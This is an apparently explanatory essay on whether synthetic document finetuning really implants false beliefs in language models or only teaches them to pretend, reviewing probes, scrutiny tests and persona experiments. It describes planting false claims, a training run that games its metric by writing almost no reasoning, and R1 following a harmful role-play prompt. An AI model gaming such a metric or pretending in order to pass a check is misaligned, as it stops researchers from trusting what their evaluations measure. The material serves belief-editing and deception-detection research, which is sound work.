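Wang and colleagues used the prompted model as a simpler method to compare with SDF, while the honey researcher used it to check the tests. If a sentence in the prompt doesn't change what a model believes, a high score for a prompted model is a false positive. MCQ Knowledge does worst by this standard, because stating the claim in the prompt was enough to raise the score.

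A reasonable objection to this is that a test can be good even if someone could fool it, as they could fool a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample. Models mostly answer direct questions with what they believe, and nobody told the SDF model to pretend.

The honey researcher accepts this for models in ordinary use, but thinks it is less reassuring for people developing ways to implant beliefs. They try many variations and keep the ones with the highest scores. A variation that taught the model to play along would score as well as one that changed the model's belief. Alignment evaluations have a similar problem. A model told that its developer is about to shut it down may treat this as the start of a story, and may behave differently than it would if it believed the threat.

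Bayes' rule shows what a test needs to be useful here:

odds of belief after the test = odds before × P(pass | belief) / P(pass | pretence).

Suppose a model seems equally likely to be believing or pretending before it takes a test. If 95% of believing models and 90% of pretending ones pass, then passing raises the probability of belief only from 50% to 51%. If 80% of believing models and 10% of pretending ones pass, it rises to 89%. A useful test is one that pretending models fail more often than believing ones do, so a harder test isn't necessarily better.

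### Telling the model to drop the act

As a control, Slocum and colleagues put the whole false universe context in a model's prompt and told it to pretend the context was true. The model did well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its beliefs. SDF models had mostly kept their implanted beliefs when told to do this. The researchers take this difference as evidence that SDF models aren't simply pretending.

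The honey model kept pretending after a similar warning, possibly because the warning was worded differently. It was told only that it had been finetuned on something false, which is no reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues also told their model to answer according to "what you actually believe", which contradicts an order to pretend.

If that is the explanation, the scrutiny test mostly detects pretence that depends on an instruction, because a second instruction can cancel the first. An SDF model has no such instruction in its prompt. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the model isn't pretending on request, but weaker evidence that it hasn't learned to pretend during training.

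*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports a similar check on Google's Gemini models. When a model was given a fictional role from the MASK honesty benchmark and then told it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when Gemini was told in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, getting it to say otherwise was very difficult. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

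The paper concludes that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a prompted model's high score isn't always a false positive. Whether a model believes a prompt may depend on how plausible the prompt is, since the models rated the Qwen prompt as far more plausible than the MASK roles. A model might well accept a prompt about which company built it, but may be less likely to accept a false claim about honey, because it has read a great deal about honey.

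### When the falsehood would hurt someone

Another way to expose pretence is to make it conflict with the model's other training. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending should stop when its answer could injure someone. Slocum and colleagues tested this with scenarios in which a false answer would cause harm. The pretending model asserted the implanted claim much less often than the SDF model did, but they report this gap only for subtle technical falsehoods and events before the knowledge cutoff.

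The honey researcher implanted a more extreme claim, that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. In the test questions, imaginary users were about to drink it undiluted. A model that believed the claim should have encouraged them, as it would if they were about to drink Gatorade. The researcher expected only the SDF model to do this, but it didn't score high either.

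The test might be impossible to pass, or SDF might not produce real beliefs, but the researcher's main guess was that the model needed more training. An online commenter who had run SDF experiments pointed out that the bleach model also scored very low on Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison, so it had probably never learned the claim properly. The commenter suspected that some of the training documents, which Qwen had written, never clearly stated the claim, or stated it and later called it fake. This is plausible, because Slocum and colleagues found that documents work much better when they agree with the universe context and state it clearly, and that realism matters much less.

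The commenter suggested filtering the documents or implanting a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with something else. For example, one could teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. A kitchen version could implant the claim that ordinary glass jars withstand 450°F, then ask whether to put one in a hot oven. The model writing the documents would then have nothing alarming to avoid.

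Even a well-designed harm test can't prove belief, because some models keep role-playing when the result is harmful. The honey researcher later gave R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a prompt written for an experiment on Claude. R1 played the part and complied with the request, even when a tag marked the setting as fictional and R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning. Dropping a claim when it becomes dangerous is fairly good evidence of pretence, but keeping it is weaker evidence of belief.

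### Training a model to pretend

If SDF works by teaching a habit of pretending, then training a model to pretend openly might have the same effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic chats with a system prompt that said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt for the test, the model no longer asserted the claims. Similar chats without the instruction had implanted claims about as well as documents do. A model trained to pretend under an instruction seems to pretend only when it is given that instruction, whereas an SDF model asserts its claim without one.

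Telling models that the documents were false had much less effect. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This reduced belief only in egregious claims. The models still learned the more plausible ones, even though, when asked, they could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy.

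An instruction to pretend at the top of each document prevented belief in egregious claims and lowered Context Comparison scores, but only the chat version prevented belief in all the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary truthful answers. This is probably the best evidence that SDF doesn't just teach pretence, though it doesn't rule out a model learning to pretend from documents that never tell it to.

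### What "Qwen3" believes

A model might also assert a falsehood because it is predicting what its assistant character would say. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this with about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a particular belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was the harmless error that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor for the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase.

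The researchers asked questions about the fact and about what Qwen3 believes. They tested the model without a system prompt and with four different ones: a short one and a longer one identifying it as Qwen, one identifying it as Claude, and one telling it to role-play as Qwen. A model that used everything it had learned should give the true answer every time, because the documents state it. A model that was predicting its character's answers should give the false answer when it is told it is Qwen and the true one when it is told it is Claude.

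Under every prompt, the trained model attributed the false belief to Qwen3. It asserted the belief as true more often when told it was Qwen than when told it was Claude, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. The effect was much smaller for mistakes that could hurt a user, such as the idea that the toxic compound nickel carbonyl forms only at industrial temperatures. Putting some of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them produced no such effect. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B acts partly like a predictor of its character, but mostly like the character itself.

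The pattern had exceptions. For the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the Claude prompt produced the false answer as often as the Qwen prompts did. The harmful beliefs may simply have been less plausible, though the researchers doubt it.

A more serious problem is that the system prompt "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to behave as the documents describe. The researchers suggest training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt.

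Ordinary SDF documents don't attribute the claim to any particular model, but researchers could easily run the same check on the cake model. If the model gives 450°F in 80% of answers with no system prompt and in 78% when told it is Claude, the answer doesn't seem to be specific to one character. If the rate falls to 20% under the Claude prompt, much of the original score may have come from the model playing a character.

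### Facts in the prompt that the model doesn't cite

The honey argument assumes that a model won't genuinely believe a claim in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger try to train a model to do so, using a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Answers that cite the prompt don't count as belief, so the unedited Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of only 9% on simple questions about the claims. After training on 10,000 false facts, it reached 86% on claims it hadn't been trained on. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts raised the rate by about the same number of percentage points.

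The test claims came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

The rule against citing the prompt also changes which claims look hard to implant. Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are usually the easiest. But the prompt-conditioned model had no other information about these events and tended to cite its prompt as the source of the claims, and its belief rate for them was well below that of ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single claim.

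A model may be pretending even if it never mentions its instructions, so Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether it would hold to the claim when challenged. They asked the model whether the claim was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. In a test with 80 facts, the original model still held the claim at the end of fewer than 1% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model. The prompt-conditioned model still resisted less well than ordinary SDF models.

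Reinforcement learning with the same rule as the reward raised the belief rate, but the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. The failed runs show how easily training can exploit the metric. At a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 100% by writing almost no reasoning, which gave it few chances to mention the prompt. In another early version, 17% of the answers that earned the reward weren't genuine examples of belief.

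### Truth probes

If behaviour can't settle whether a model is pretending, its internal activations might. A pretending model should still represent the claim as false somewhere, even while it writes that the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with truth probes, which compute

P(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, w and b are learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The examples were 200 true and false statements about which category an encyclopedia entry belongs to, such as company or plant. The researchers then applied the probe to questions about each implanted claim. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe called the false answer true *and* the true answer false.

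Both SDF and prompted models scored high by this measure on all but the most egregious claims. But prompted models quickly gave up these claims when challenged, so a standard truth probe doesn't seem to distinguish firm belief from going along with the prompt. Telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the probe's score more for prompted models than for SDF models, as it had with their written answers.

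The probe's scores also depend on format. Its training examples were two-option questions with an answer filled in, and it gave high scores to implanted claims in that format. When the same claims appeared in ordinary chat answers, the scores were more moderate, and the unedited model also scored high. The measured change was therefore smaller, perhaps because the probe works less well on text unlike its training examples.

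A stricter probe looks for any sign that marks the implanted claims as false. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with nothing implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining subject, and repeated this for every subject. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

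The probe may pick out a claim even if the model believes it. The researchers included true implanted claims to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic training, and without them it caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff. Even with them, other differences could remain. To see what the probe relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal or conventional.

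The last kind of feature probably reflects the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. A baker can be surprised by the claim that cakes need 450°F and still believe it. The features for hypotheticals are more worrying, because a model that stored the cake claim as a "what if" would be close to pretending.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove belief either. These probes test for a single direction in the activations, so they could miss a more complicated difference.

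### Counting falsity words

The Jacobian lens, a newer tool from Anthropic, translates a model's intermediate activations into words. For each layer l, researchers fit a matrix Jₗ that approximates how the activations hₗ at that layer affect the final layer. They then score every word in the vocabulary with

U · norm(Jₗhₗ),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix it normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token.

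Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count per position just after the model has read a claim in its prompt, before any question.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
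| SDF on one claim | The claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Another false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The ordinary SDF result is encouraging because falsity words disappear for the implanted claim but not for other falsehoods. The prompt-conditioned model's result is harder to interpret. When Sutradhar and Roger gave the original model plainly false statements in an ordinary system prompt, outside the special tag, it averaged 1.74 falsity words. The trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 for the same statements, and they used almost no falsity words inside the tag.

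Training made words like "false" rarer in the lens output for false statements in the prompt generally. The model may have learned to believe what it reads there. But the lens shows which words the activations push the model towards, so these words could also become rarer if the model had learned never to dispute its prompt, even without believing it.

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the counts predicted how often the model held to a claim when users pushed back. After reinforcement learning, it gave in more often on claims with higher counts (a rank correlation of −0.37 between the count and holding the claim). Before reinforcement learning, there was almost no relationship (0.03).

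*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why it is hard to validate a detector of knowing falsehoods. Validation requires examples in which a model definitely believes one thing and says another. But a model that gives a wrong answer may be repeating a trained response without drawing on what it knows. It may be role-playing, in which case it isn't clear whether its lines count as falsehoods. Or the prompt may have changed its belief, so that the false answer is sincere. Researchers would have to rule out all three possibilities before they could label the examples, and that would take the same information the detector is meant to provide.

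The honey prompt may be the closest thing to a labelled example of pretence, since one sentence is very unlikely to convince Llama that honey spoils. Researchers could run the Jacobian lens and the stricter probe on Llama with this prompt and on an SDF model trained on the same claim. If the lens found many falsity words in the prompted model and almost none in the SDF model, a low count would be fairly good evidence that a model isn't pretending. If it found almost none in either, the low counts in the table would be weak evidence about belief.
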